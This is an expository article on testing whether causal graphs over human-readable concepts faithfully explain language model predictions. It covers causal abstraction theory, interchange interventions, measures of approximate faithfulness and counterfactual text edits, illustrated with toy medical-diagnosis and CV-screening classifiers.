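# Causal graphs over human-readable concepts as explanations of language model predictions

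## What a causal graph over concepts claims about a language model

A causal graph over concepts is a diagram that explains why a language model gave a particular answer. One node represents the answer, and the others represent concepts, which are properties of a text that a person can name and judge, such as "mentions fever". Arrows run from causes to effects. The explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. An explanation can easily be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful.

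Suppose a language model sorts patients' descriptions of their symptoms into migraine, sinusitis or influenza. It reads "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" and answers migraine. The sentence comes from *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to introduce a method for drawing causal graphs over concepts. A simple graph for this model has nodes for light sensitivity, fever and facial pressure, with an arrow from each to the diagnosis. For this patient, light sensitivity is present and the other two are absent. These concepts are realistic. When Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had three language models propose concepts that separate the three diseases, all three models proposed these and nasal congestion, and two also proposed fatigue. None proposed headache, probably because it does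 too little to tell the diseases apart.

A hospital considering this classifier would want to know whether it relies on light sensitivity or on something that merely tends to accompany migraine in medical texts, such as the patient being a woman. An employer has the same worry about a model that screens CVs. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on explanation methods lists the questions behind such worries: whether a model copes with particular kinds of input, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy. Test accuracy doesn't answer these questions, since two models can score alike but reach their predictions differently. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues found that even models with similar lists of symptoms produced graphs with different arrows.

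Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably show what drove its answer. It will probably reply that headaches made worse by light are typical of migraine. But medical writing often links light to migraine, so a model trained on it can produce that reply whatever drove its answer. The reply would look just as sensible if the word "strong" had decided the answer. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models' explanations of themselves were often unfaithful.

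Another option is to look inside the model. A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention components carry information from one position in the text to another, so the list at "light" can reflect the earlier "gets worse". Other components rework each list on its own. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares them to a memory that components read from and write to. The model uses the final layer's list for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, and here "migraine" has the highest probability.

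Anyone who has the model's weights can recompute all of this. In that sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about the network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. But the hospital can't use these facts, because nothing in billions of multiplications is labelled "light sensitivity". A concept graph is meant to simplify them into something people can use. The danger is that the graph may be what Geiger and colleagues call a "just-so" story, with no connection to the model's inner workings.

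### Variables, arrows and interventions

The arrows get their meaning from the theory of causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and, where needed, random noise. Suppose the equation for the diagnosis gives influenza if fever is present, sinusitis if there is facial pressure but no fever, migraine if light sensitivity is the only one of the three symptoms present, and influenza if all three are absent. (Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instructed their models to use influenza as the default in much this way.) The graph holds less information than the equation because it shows which variables the equation depends on but not how they combine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes.

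Geiger and colleagues give an exact condition for an arrow. Write F_X for the equation that computes X. There is an arrow from Y to X just in case some setting z of all the other variables, and some pair of values y and y′, give

F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y′).

An arrow from Y to X means that there is at least one situation in which changing Y alone changes X. Light sensitivity meets this condition because, when fever and facial pressure are both absent, switching it on moves the diagnosis from influenza to migraine. It therefore has an arrow to the diagnosis, even though it makes no difference in a patient with a fever. One clean case in which changing a concept matters is enough to show that a missing arrow should be there, but an arrow can't be refuted by any number of texts in which the change does nothing.

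Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables the graph includes. Adding a node for "migraine-type headache" between light sensitivity and the diagnosis may replace the single arrow with a path of two arrows.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Formally, a constant replaces that variable's equation and all the other equations stay the same. This differs from observing a value. To test explanation methods in *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote a structural causal model of patients and had GPT-4o compose forum posts from the values it generated. In their model, migraine tends to cause both dizziness and light sensitivity, so learning that a patient is dizzy should make us think light sensitivity is more likely. But if we make the patient dizzy, say by spinning them round, their reaction to light doesn't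 change. Migraine is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other.

Confounding also affects explanations of the classifier. Posts that mention dizziness will often get the answer "migraine" even if the model ignores dizziness, because the same posts tend to mention light. Counting answers therefore can't show whether the model uses dizziness, but we can test this by changing whether a post mentions dizziness while keeping what it says about light the same.

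A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. In the CV data of Toker and colleagues, gender affects a candidate's quality rating only through education and its effects, such as work experience. In their medical data, light sensitivity mediates part of the effect of migraine on headache, since bright light makes the headache worse.

A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different and the noise had stayed the same. Toker and colleagues compute headache by adding 0.7 for migraine or 0.4 for sinusitis, 0.3 times the level of light sensitivity, 0.3 times the level of congestion, and a noise term, then rounding to 0 (absent), 1 (mild) or 2 (strong). Suppose a migraine patient has strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a noise term of 0.3. The sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, so the headache is strong. Without the light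 sensitivity, the sum would have been 1.0 and the headache mild. The patient would still have had migraine, because symptoms don't cause diseases in this model.

### Three things called a causal graph

The graph of the headache classifier, in which an arrow runs from light sensitivity to the diagnosis, describes something different from the previous graph, so that last point is not a problem for it. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues separate three uses of the term in work on language models.

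One is a graph of the network's own parts. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the whole computation of a network as a causal graph whose nodes are neurons, attention heads or larger pieces, and whose arrows mean that the output of one piece enters the computation of another. The full graph is too big to read, so researchers look for the pieces that mediate the behaviour they care about. They run the network on a text x, in which a piece z takes its natural value z₁, then run it again with z forced to another value z₂, and compare some measure m of the output:

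IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

This difference is the indirect effect of z, and "do" marks an intervention. Such graphs can be coarse. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps roughly where five models store symptoms, diseases and drugs, and places most of Llama3.3-70B's medical processing in the first half of its layers.

Nodes that represent a model's internal activity can also resemble human-readable concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It found patterns of activity, labelled "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", each feeding the next. When the researchers suppressed the Texas pattern and activated the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. The nodes have readable names, but they are parts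 of the model's computation that the researchers found first and labelled afterwards.

In the second use, a graph describes how texts come to be written, and its arrows run from concepts to text to prediction. The patient model of Toker and colleagues is an example. Its arrows describe patients and what they write, so one points from migraine to light sensitivity. Removing the light sensitivity changes the post, which may change the classifier's answer, but the patient's disease stays the same. Researchers usually assume such a graph in advance, perhaps with an expert's help, and use it to decide what to hold fixed when they measure a concept's effect.

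The headache graph is an example of the remaining use, which describes how the model goes from text to concepts to a prediction. Its arrow from light sensitivity to the diagnosis means that the model is more likely to answer migraine when it detects light sensitivity in the text. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues present this use as new. Because medical knowledge can't provide such a graph, they infer it from the concept labels that the model itself assigns to many texts.

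In the hiring case, an arrow from gender to education can mean two very different things. If the graph describes how CVs come to be written, the arrow means that men and women in the data tend to have different degrees. If the graph describes how a classifier processes CVs, the arrow means that the classifier represents the same degree differently depending on whether the candidate is a man or a woman, which would be grounds for withdrawing the classifier.

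Agreement with medical knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a reading graph is faithful. If a classifier has learned a medically wrong association, a faithful graph will show it, so a graph that a doctor approves of will be misleading.

### What a reading graph commits its author to

In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald quotes a 2016 complaint that relatively little work had gone into clarifying what a person commits to by endorsing a causal model. Endorsing the headache graph involves four commitments.

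1. The network has internal states that stand for light sensitivity, fever and facial pressure. Millière and Buckner take three conditions for this from philosophical theories of representation. The state must carry information about the concept, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be able to get the concept wrong. Carrying information is the easiest to meet and shows little by itself. In their comparison, someone with the right apparatus could decode a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond, and the pond would still not represent the word. Getting it wrong might look like this: a patient writes that the headache began under the bright lights of a concert, the state for light sensitivity switches on although light did no harm, and the answer tips towards migraine. Answers alone cannot establish any of this, because a network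 that only checks for "light" near "headache" would give the same diagnosis on most texts.

2. The arrows are routes of influence inside the network. It is not enough that the state for light sensitivity tends to be on when the answer is migraine. The computation of the answer has to make use of it.

3. Where there is no arrow, there is no direct influence. The headache graph has no arrow between fever and light sensitivity, so registering a fever should leave the state for light sensitivity alone. It also has no arrow from the text straight to the diagnosis, which means that whatever the patient writes can affect the answer only by way of the three concepts. The patient's sex, the length of the post and the word "strong" should make no difference of their own. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues build this restriction into their graphs from the start, so it is an assumption of the method and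 not something they discovered. With only three concepts it is hard to believe of any large model, and the practical question is how nearly it holds.

4. Changing a node changes the answer as the equations predict. A bare graph promises only that the answer depends on each concept somewhere. With its equation, the headache graph makes definite predictions, including for combinations: remove light sensitivity and the answer becomes influenza, or keep it and add facial pressure, and the answer becomes sinusitis.

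Experiments can test the last commitment most directly, but it matters what they change. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues illustrate the removal of light sensitivity with the rewritten sentence "I feel a strong headache since this morning." This sentence removes the mention of light but also adds how long the headache has lasted, so either change could be responsible if the answer changes. Even a perfect rewrite intervenes on the text, whereas the graph describes states inside the network that come after the text. Testing the graph there requires a rule for matching activations to concepts and a standard for when the graph and the network agree. The theory of causal abstraction provides both.

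## When a concept graph counts as a faithful abstraction of a network

A concept graph with its equations is a high-level causal model, and the network is a low-level one, with an equation for every activation. Roughly, the graph is faithful if experiments on it give results that match those of the corresponding experiments on the network. Most of the theory is about how to decide which experiments correspond, because a loose rule lets almost any graph count as faithful.

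A smaller classifier than the earlier one is enough to show how the definitions work. It answers only "migraine" or "not migraine", and the graph proposed for it has two concepts and the equation

migraine = light sensitivity AND NOT fever.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave the definition on which the later ones build. It needs two functions. The first, τ, turns a complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. For the classifier, τ takes all the activations and returns values for light sensitivity, fever and the answer. The second function, ω, turns each permitted intervention on the low-level model into an intervention on the high-level model. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of the low-level model L if, for every permitted low-level intervention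 i,

τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i)).

Here P_L^do(i) is the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and P_H^do(ω(i)) is the distribution over high-level states after the corresponding intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result into concepts. On the right, we translate the intervention into concepts and then carry it out on the graph. Both routes must end in the same place. A network without randomness has just one state for a given input and intervention, so for networks Geiger and colleagues use a simpler equation:

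τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where Solve gives the values that satisfy all of a model's equations and the subscript marks the intervention.

The function ω has to meet two conditions. First, every permitted intervention on the graph must have at least one counterpart on the network, so that the graph's predictions about interventions can be tested. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, their high-level counterparts must be related in the same way. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example in which, without this second condition, a low-level system with no intervention corresponds to a high-level system in which a variable has already been fixed.

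Their motivating example comes from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that raised it through different diets reached opposite conclusions. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so no equation that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol can be correct for both. A concept graph can have the same problem. In the earlier classifier with three diseases, a node for "fever or facial pressure" would combine a symptom that leads to influenza with one that leads to sinusitis. Setting that node to "present" would have no definite effect on the diagnosis.

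### Abstraction and constructive abstraction

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) uses a series of examples to show that exact transformation is too permissive. In one, two unrelated models each have only one possible background condition, and the only intervention allowed is the empty one, which leaves a model unchanged. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other if τ maps every state of one to the state the other is in. Comparing a graph with a classifier on a single text, without intervening on anything, would be just as uninformative.

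In another of their examples, two models agree on every permitted intervention although only one has an arrow from X₁ to X₂. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, and in the second the two variables are independent. The permitted interventions on the first model set only X₁, while those on the second set both variables to the same value. The models agree if ω pairs "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1".

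Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving ω from τ, so that nobody can choose it to suit the graph. Suppose an intervention sets some activations X to the values x. Many complete network states are compatible with this, and τ turns them into a set of high-level states. The intervention corresponds to setting the concepts Y to y if that set contains exactly the high-level states in which Y has the value y:

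ω_τ(X ← x) = (Y ← y) if τ({low-level states with X = x}) = {high-level states with Y = y}.

An intervention that has no such counterpart drops out of the comparison. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if it meets three conditions:

1. Every high-level state is the translation of some low-level state.
2. Every low-level background condition has a high-level counterpart, with none left over on the high level, such that the two routes agree under every permitted intervention.
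3. The permitted high-level interventions are exactly the counterparts of the permitted low-level ones.

If, on top of this, every conceivable intervention on the high-level model has a low-level counterpart, the abstraction is strong.

Constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each concept has its own part of the network. The low-level variables fall into non-overlapping cells Z₁, …, Zₙ, one for each of the n high-level variables, and a further cell Zₙ₊₁ holds whatever is left over. The translation must then split into separate functions, each of which looks at one cell only:

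τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)).

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction and as particularly useful for AI models. The cells and their functions together form the alignment map, which matches each concept to the part of the activations that represents it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application of the theory to networks, notes that the functions for the cells completely determine τ. Since τ determines ω, a graph published with an alignment map specifies exactly which experiments would refute it.

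A falling object illustrates why it matters that cells don't overlap. A high-level description of an object with velocity v, height h and mass m might use its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh. Changing the mass changes both energies by amounts that depend on the velocity and height. An intervention on mass therefore doesn't correspond to setting either energy to a particular value. Beckers and Halpern can keep the energy description only by forbidding interventions on mass alone, which leaves an abstraction but not a strong one.

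Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment map amounts to three simplifications: leaving out the activations in the leftover cell, merging each remaining cell into one variable, and merging some of that variable's values. A concept graph that records light sensitivity only as present or absent merges mild and strong cases, which is legitimate only if the rest of the network treats them the same. Too much detail can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

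### Two networks that give the same answers

Testing an alignment map on a network means putting new values into a cell, and numbers picked at random may be ones the network never produces. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the values from another input. The experimenter runs the network on a source text and records the activations in the cell. Then the experimenter runs it on a base text, replaces the activations in that cell with the recorded ones and lets the network compute the rest. The corresponding step on the graph is to start from the base text's concepts and set the one concept to its value in the source text. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the graph's prediction:

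IIA = E_{i∼P}[1{out(τ(Solve(L_i))) = out(Solve(H_ω(i)))}].

P is the distribution of the swaps i, "out" extracts the answer, and the bracket 1{…} is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues point out that this measure equals ordinary accuracy when every text is its own source.

Two tiny networks, A and B, each have two hidden units. In network A, one unit stores light sensitivity, the other stores fever, and the output combines them by the rule. In network B, the first unit already stores "light sensitivity and not fever", the second stores fever, and the output copies the first unit. Both networks output "migraine" for a patient with light sensitivity and no fever, and "not migraine" for the other three kinds of patient, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

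The four possible patients form 16 ordered pairs of base and source. In each pair, we replace the base's value for the first unit, which we hypothesize represents light sensitivity, with the source's value. The table shows the answers after the swap. Because the swap overwrites the base patient's own light sensitivity, each combination of a source and a base fever status covers two pairs.

| Source patient | Rule and network A, base without fever | Rule and network A, base with fever | Network B, any base |
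|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | Not migraine | Not migraine | Not migraine |
| Fever only | Not migraine | Not migraine | Not migraine |
| Light sensitivity only | Migraine | Not migraine | Migraine |
| Both symptoms | Migraine | Not migraine | Not migraine |

Network A agrees with the rule in all 16 pairs and network B in 12. B disagrees with the rule when the source patient has light sensitivity and the two patients differ in whether they have a fever. Its first unit encodes the source patient's fever status along with the light sensitivity, so the swap changes both concepts.

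This failure means that the proposed alignment map isn't a function. B's first unit is 0 for a patient with neither symptom, for one with only a fever, and for one with both, so the map would have to assign 0 to both "no light sensitivity" and "light sensitivity". Geiger and colleagues note that abstraction fails for an alignment whenever different inputs produce the same internal state but require different concept values. Using both units doesn't help, because patients with only a fever and patients with both symptoms produce the same pair of values. No alignment map can recover light sensitivity for patients with a fever, because B's hidden layer doesn't contain that information.

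B has its own faithful graph, which consists of a single concept, "light sensitivity without fever", and an arrow from it to the answer. Swapping the first unit gives the result this graph predicts in all 16 pairs.

An accuracy of 75% is not even partial support for the two-concept graph, because a swap that has no effect can score the same. Suppose we swap B's second unit instead, on the hypothesis that it stands for fever. The unit records fever perfectly, but the output never uses it, so the swap changes nothing. The accuracy is still 12 out of 16, because in 12 of the pairs the rule predicts the answer that the base patient would have received anyway. Only the four pairs in which the rule predicts a changed answer show whether the swap had an effect. On those four, B's second unit scores zero, and its first unit, tested for light sensitivity, scores three out of four. To interpret an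 interchange intervention accuracy, readers need to know what accuracy a swap with no effect would achieve.

### Concepts spread over several units

Network A is convenient because each concept has its own unit. In real networks, one unit usually helps represent several concepts, and each concept involves many units, so the cells of a constructive abstraction would overlap. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to such distributed representations in the 2025 version of their paper.

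They illustrate the problem with a rotation by 20 degrees, which we can apply to network A. Writing light sensitivity as l and fever as f, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, the units now hold

u₁ = 0.94l + 0.34f and u₂ = −0.34l + 0.94f,

and the output layer undoes the rotation before applying the rule. The new network keeps the two concepts just as separate as before, but no single unit stands for either. If we copy u₁ from a patient with only light sensitivity into a patient with neither symptom, the output layer recovers a light sensitivity of 0.88 and a fever of 0.32. The swap has partly switched on a fever that neither patient had.

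The solution is to first describe the activations in new coordinates. A bijective translation matches each pattern of activations to exactly one pattern in the new coordinates, and vice versa, so it loses no information. In the example, the translation rotates the units back by 20 degrees. A distributed interchange intervention translates the activations, swaps the coordinate that stands for the concept, translates back and runs the rest of the network. Constructive abstraction then applies to the translated network. Geiger and colleagues prove that a bijective translation is always an exact transformation, so if the graph fails, the problem is how the new coordinates are matched to concepts.

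Under such an intervention, each unit's new value depends partly on its old one instead of being a constant. For these more general interventions to count as setting variables, the theory requires two properties. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must have the same effect as the second setting alone. Fixing the tens digit of a stored number has both properties, so we can treat each digit as a variable even though the network stores one number. Switching a unit to the opposite of its current value lacks the second property, since doing it twice restores the original value.

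If the linear representation hypothesis is right, networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of their activations, and a rotation is the natural way to translate between activations and concepts. Nobody knows the right rotation for a language model in advance, so researchers train one. However, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify how flexible this translation, or alignment map, may be. This is a serious gap because an unrestricted alignment map can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. In a short survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Zhang (2024) criticises the theory for mainly formalising existing methods and for being more about equivalence than true abstraction.

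### What approximate abstraction gives up

All the definitions so far are all-or-nothing, and a graph of a few concepts is very unlikely to match a large language model exactly. Geiger and colleagues therefore define graded faithfulness. Their score is

S_{i∼P}[Sim(τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)))].

Sim measures how similar the results of the two routes are, P sets how often each intervention is tried, and S summarises these similarities in one number, such as their average. If that number exceeds a chosen cutoff η, the graph is an η-approximate abstraction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which Sim checks only whether the answers match and S is the average.

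Each of these choices can hide an error. One example takes ordinary addition, with the sum rounded down to the nearest ten, and compares it with a model that rounds each number down to the nearest ten before adding. The model is exactly right for 55% of pairs of last digits and off by 10 for the other 45%, which add up to ten or more. The average error is therefore 4.5, although the model is never off by that amount. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error instead of the average. By that standard network B fails outright, because it gives the opposite of the predicted answer for some pairs, whereas averaging gives it 75%.

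*Approximate Causal Abstraction* also proves that under certain conditions, including that τ is constructive, a graph that approximately abstracts a network is an exact abstraction of some similar network. A graph with a good but imperfect score therefore exactly describes a network similar to the hospital's classifier. That may be good enough, unless the two networks differ on the patients the hospital worries about.

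Every score also depends on which interventions the experimenter permits. Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters in three groups, where a campaign may run either or both of two advertisements. A high-level model that tracks only the number of votes from each group works well, but only because the permitted interventions change the advertisements. An intervention that makes the third voter vote yes has no counterpart in this model. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples would no longer be exact if they allowed more low-level interventions.

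For the headache classifier, a set that is too narrow can hide B's errors, which all involve a base and a source that differ in fever. If a clinic tests the network only on patients without a fever, B passes every swap and the two-concept graph looks perfect, but this result does not carry over to patients with a fever. A set that is too wide can be unfair to the graph, because it forces the network into states that no text would produce and counts the resulting odd behaviour against the graph.

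Even with a sensible set of interventions, the number of tests grows fast. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source. Replacing two cells with values from different sources raises the count to 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. A computer can verify that this network and the algorithm agree under every permitted intervention. Nobody can do the same for all the posts that patients might write, so any score for a language model is an estimate from a sample.

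### How graded measures fared on systems of known structure

With a language model, there is usually no independent way to check whether a graph that scores well is correct. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues therefore tested the scores on systems whose correct high-level description is already known. They had reason to worry, because in 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to recover meaningful facts about its organisation, even though a microprocessor is fully observable and has a tidy, modular design.

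The benchmark contains ten systems, including a simulated gas that obeys a gas law, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, transistor circuits, an old microprocessor, and a small transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers. For each system, Méloux and colleagues wrote the correct high-level model and alignment map by hand, then made broken versions. They compared more than thirty measures. To count as good, a measure had to give a normalised error of at most 0.10 for a correct description and at least 0.15 for a broken one.

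Measures that only compare outputs, or look for information about the high-level variables in the low-level states, were not reliable. Some assigned large errors even to correct descriptions. Causal measures did best overall, but six further experiments showed differences among them. Each experiment paired a valid description with a broken one that either looked identical from observation alone or failed only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the fault in two of the six. It can miss faults partly because it checks only the final output, so the intermediate variables may not behave as the graph says even when the score is perfect.

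Méloux and colleagues propose a new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, which caught all six. For a low-level intervention μ, its high-level counterpart ν and a set Y of high-level variables, it computes

D(H(Y | do(ν)), τ_Y(L(cell(Y) | do(μ)))),

where D measures the distance between the two results, and then averages over many interventions. It can compare any of the high-level variables and intervene on several at once. It also sometimes scrambles the leftover cell, which the graph claims is irrelevant. Without this last step, the same measure missed two of the six faults.

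Scrambling can reveal an error that swaps miss. Suppose a variant of network A has a third unit that detects the word "strong" and reverses the answer whenever the unit is on. If none of the test posts contains the word, the first unit still passes all 16 swaps. But the graph is wrong, because it implies that nothing outside its two concepts affects the answer. Without new posts, the only way to catch this error is to interfere with the third unit, which the graph leaves out.

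For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a broken description from a correct one almost every time, although the gas needed more. The number needed depends on how rare the error is. Méloux and colleagues gave the compiled transformer a wrong description that misplaces the first number only when it is the smallest of ℓ numbers, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, an error that affects a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions to find, however large the network is. If a graph of the hospital's classifier is wrong about one patient in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

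These results are a strong reason not to rely on interchange intervention accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that the new measure would work on a large language model. Its inventors also chose the systems, designed the faults, and already had the right alignment map in every case. They acknowledge that their measure does not rule out maps contrived to make a bad graph pass.

Scrambling the leftover cell is a much harsher test for a language model than for a circuit. The leftover activations include what the model needs to process grammar and produce an answer in the right form, so random noise there could ruin the answer even if the graph is right about how the concepts matter. In one of the six experiments, scrambling already made the measure less reliable, because the noise occasionally pushed a correctly described system into states it would not normally reach. Filling the leftover cell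 with activations from other real posts would disrupt the model less and still test whether the graph has left out something important.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The two networks also help explain an argument in *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about when claims about the insides of language models are justified. The argument uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has observation on the lowest rung, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one.

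The main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict refusals, we may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, we may say that this intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will still work against new ways of tricking the model. If we find a change in the activations that would have made the model refuse one prompt that tricked it, we have learned something about that prompt only.

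Network B's second unit matches fever perfectly but has no effect on the answer, which shows how large the gap between observation and intervention can be. B's first unit shows the limits of intervention. Switching it on makes the network answer "migraine" for every patient, and the unit matches light sensitivity in three of the four kinds of patient. This evidence supports only the claim that the unit controls the answer, though a researcher could easily conclude that it is the model's light-sensitivity unit.

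An intervention that produces an effect also does not show that the component was necessary. If a network has two copies of a light-sensitivity unit and either is enough for a migraine answer, switching on one copy will produce the answer, but removing one copy when both are on will not change it. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, but add that even this does not rule out other routes.

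To evaluate a counterfactual, we must specify what stays fixed. Suppose a patient has both symptoms and the classifier predicts "not migraine". We want to know whether it would have predicted "migraine" if the patient had not had a fever. If we remove the fever from the post, both networks predict "migraine". If we instead switch off the fever unit and leave the other unit as it was, only A does.

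In a network without randomness, we can find out what would have happened if one activation had been different by changing it and running the same text again. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about raw activations when they consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled supervision. The difficulty they describe does arise for concepts, because someone has to choose the alignment map, which determines which change to the activations counts as "no fever".

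Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what each method could establish, to see how often researchers claim too much. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, and Joshi and colleagues attribute it more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

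Joshi and colleagues also point out that evidence often can't single out one explanation, only a class of explanations that fit it equally well, and that this class depends on what the experimenter varied. This applies to every test of a concept graph. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them. Similarly, if every post that mentions light also says that light makes the headache worse, even 16 successful swaps out of 16 wouldn't show whether network A's first unit stands for light sensitivity or for any mention of light. To separate the two, we need posts in which one occurs without the other, such as the earlier one about a headache that began at a concert.

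## Evidence from changing concepts in the text

The simplest way to test a concept graph is to rewrite a patient's post so that one concept changes, run the classifier on both versions and compare the predictions. Suppose the headache classifier gives a post 80% for migraine, 5% for sinusitis and 15% for influenza. After we remove the light sensitivity, it gives 30%, 10% and 55%, with the remaining 5% assigned to no disease. The effect of removing light sensitivity from this post is a change of −50, +5 and +40 percentage points. Measuring this requires only queries to the classifier, not access to its activations, so a hospital can do it even if the company that supplies the classifier keeps the weights secret.

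### Average and individual effects

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defined the average version of this quantity for image classifiers. For a classifier f and a concept C that changes from c to c′, it is

CaCE_f(C, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)].

X is now a text, and E averages over the texts that people would write under each intervention. The "do" prevents confounding in the comparison.

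Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined the individual effect for one text x:

ICaCE_f(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x).

U is the situation in which someone wrote the text, such as who they are and what happened to them, and u is the value of U for x. In practice, researchers obtain one counterfactual text x′ and compute f(x′) − f(x).

The average effect of a concept can hide its effects on individual texts. If a hiring classifier favours men for engineering jobs and equally favours women for nursing jobs, the average effect of gender can be zero even though gender influences every rating. But a single poor rewrite can distort an individual effect, whereas random errors tend to cancel out in an average.

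### Total and direct effects

When one concept causes another, it is unclear what "changing one concept" means. In the CV data of Toker and colleagues, the equation for education adds up number codes for gender, race and age group, multiplies the sum by 0.4, adds noise and rounds the result to a level from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The equation is for generating data and isn't meant to describe real people. For a woman (coded 0) whose other two codes add up to 2 and whose noise term is 0.5, the result is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she had been a man (coded 1), the result would have been 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's.

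For a woman with a bachelor's degree, the total effect of gender compares her CV with that of a man with a master's, while the direct effect compares it with that of a man with a bachelor's. If a classifier does not use gender, the direct effect is zero, but the total effect can still be large because the classifier scores the higher degree better. An employer worried about discrimination by the classifier therefore needs the direct effect, which also corresponds more closely to an arrow in a reading graph.

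### From human editors to language models

*CEBaB* was the first large set of human-written counterfactual texts for comparing explanation methods. Abraham and colleagues started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change what a review conveyed about food, service, ambiance or noise. One toy example changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" into a review with a friendly waiter. The result was 15,089 texts, and other workers rated each one from one to five stars.

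With such pairs, a concept's effect is the average difference between the two texts' ratings. Changing the service from bad to good raised the ratings of BERT, a small language model trained on these reviews, by 1.42 stars on average. It raised people's ratings by only 0.98 stars, so BERT overweighted service. For food, the effects were close, at 1.90 stars for BERT and 1.84 for people.

Most explanation methods estimated these effects badly. A simple baseline did as well as or better than all of them by picking another real review with the desired combination of concepts, without any rewriting.

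Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, then used ChatGPT to change concepts in texts. Their prompt told it to keep confounders fixed. Measuring a direct effect, unlike a total effect, also requires keeping mediators fixed. They compared this with matching, which searches a pool of existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise as similar as possible. Averaged over five classifiers, the error was 0.30 for ChatGPT given a few examples, 0.52 for the best matching method and 0.66 for matching at random. Matching was up to a thousand times faster than generating counterfactuals.

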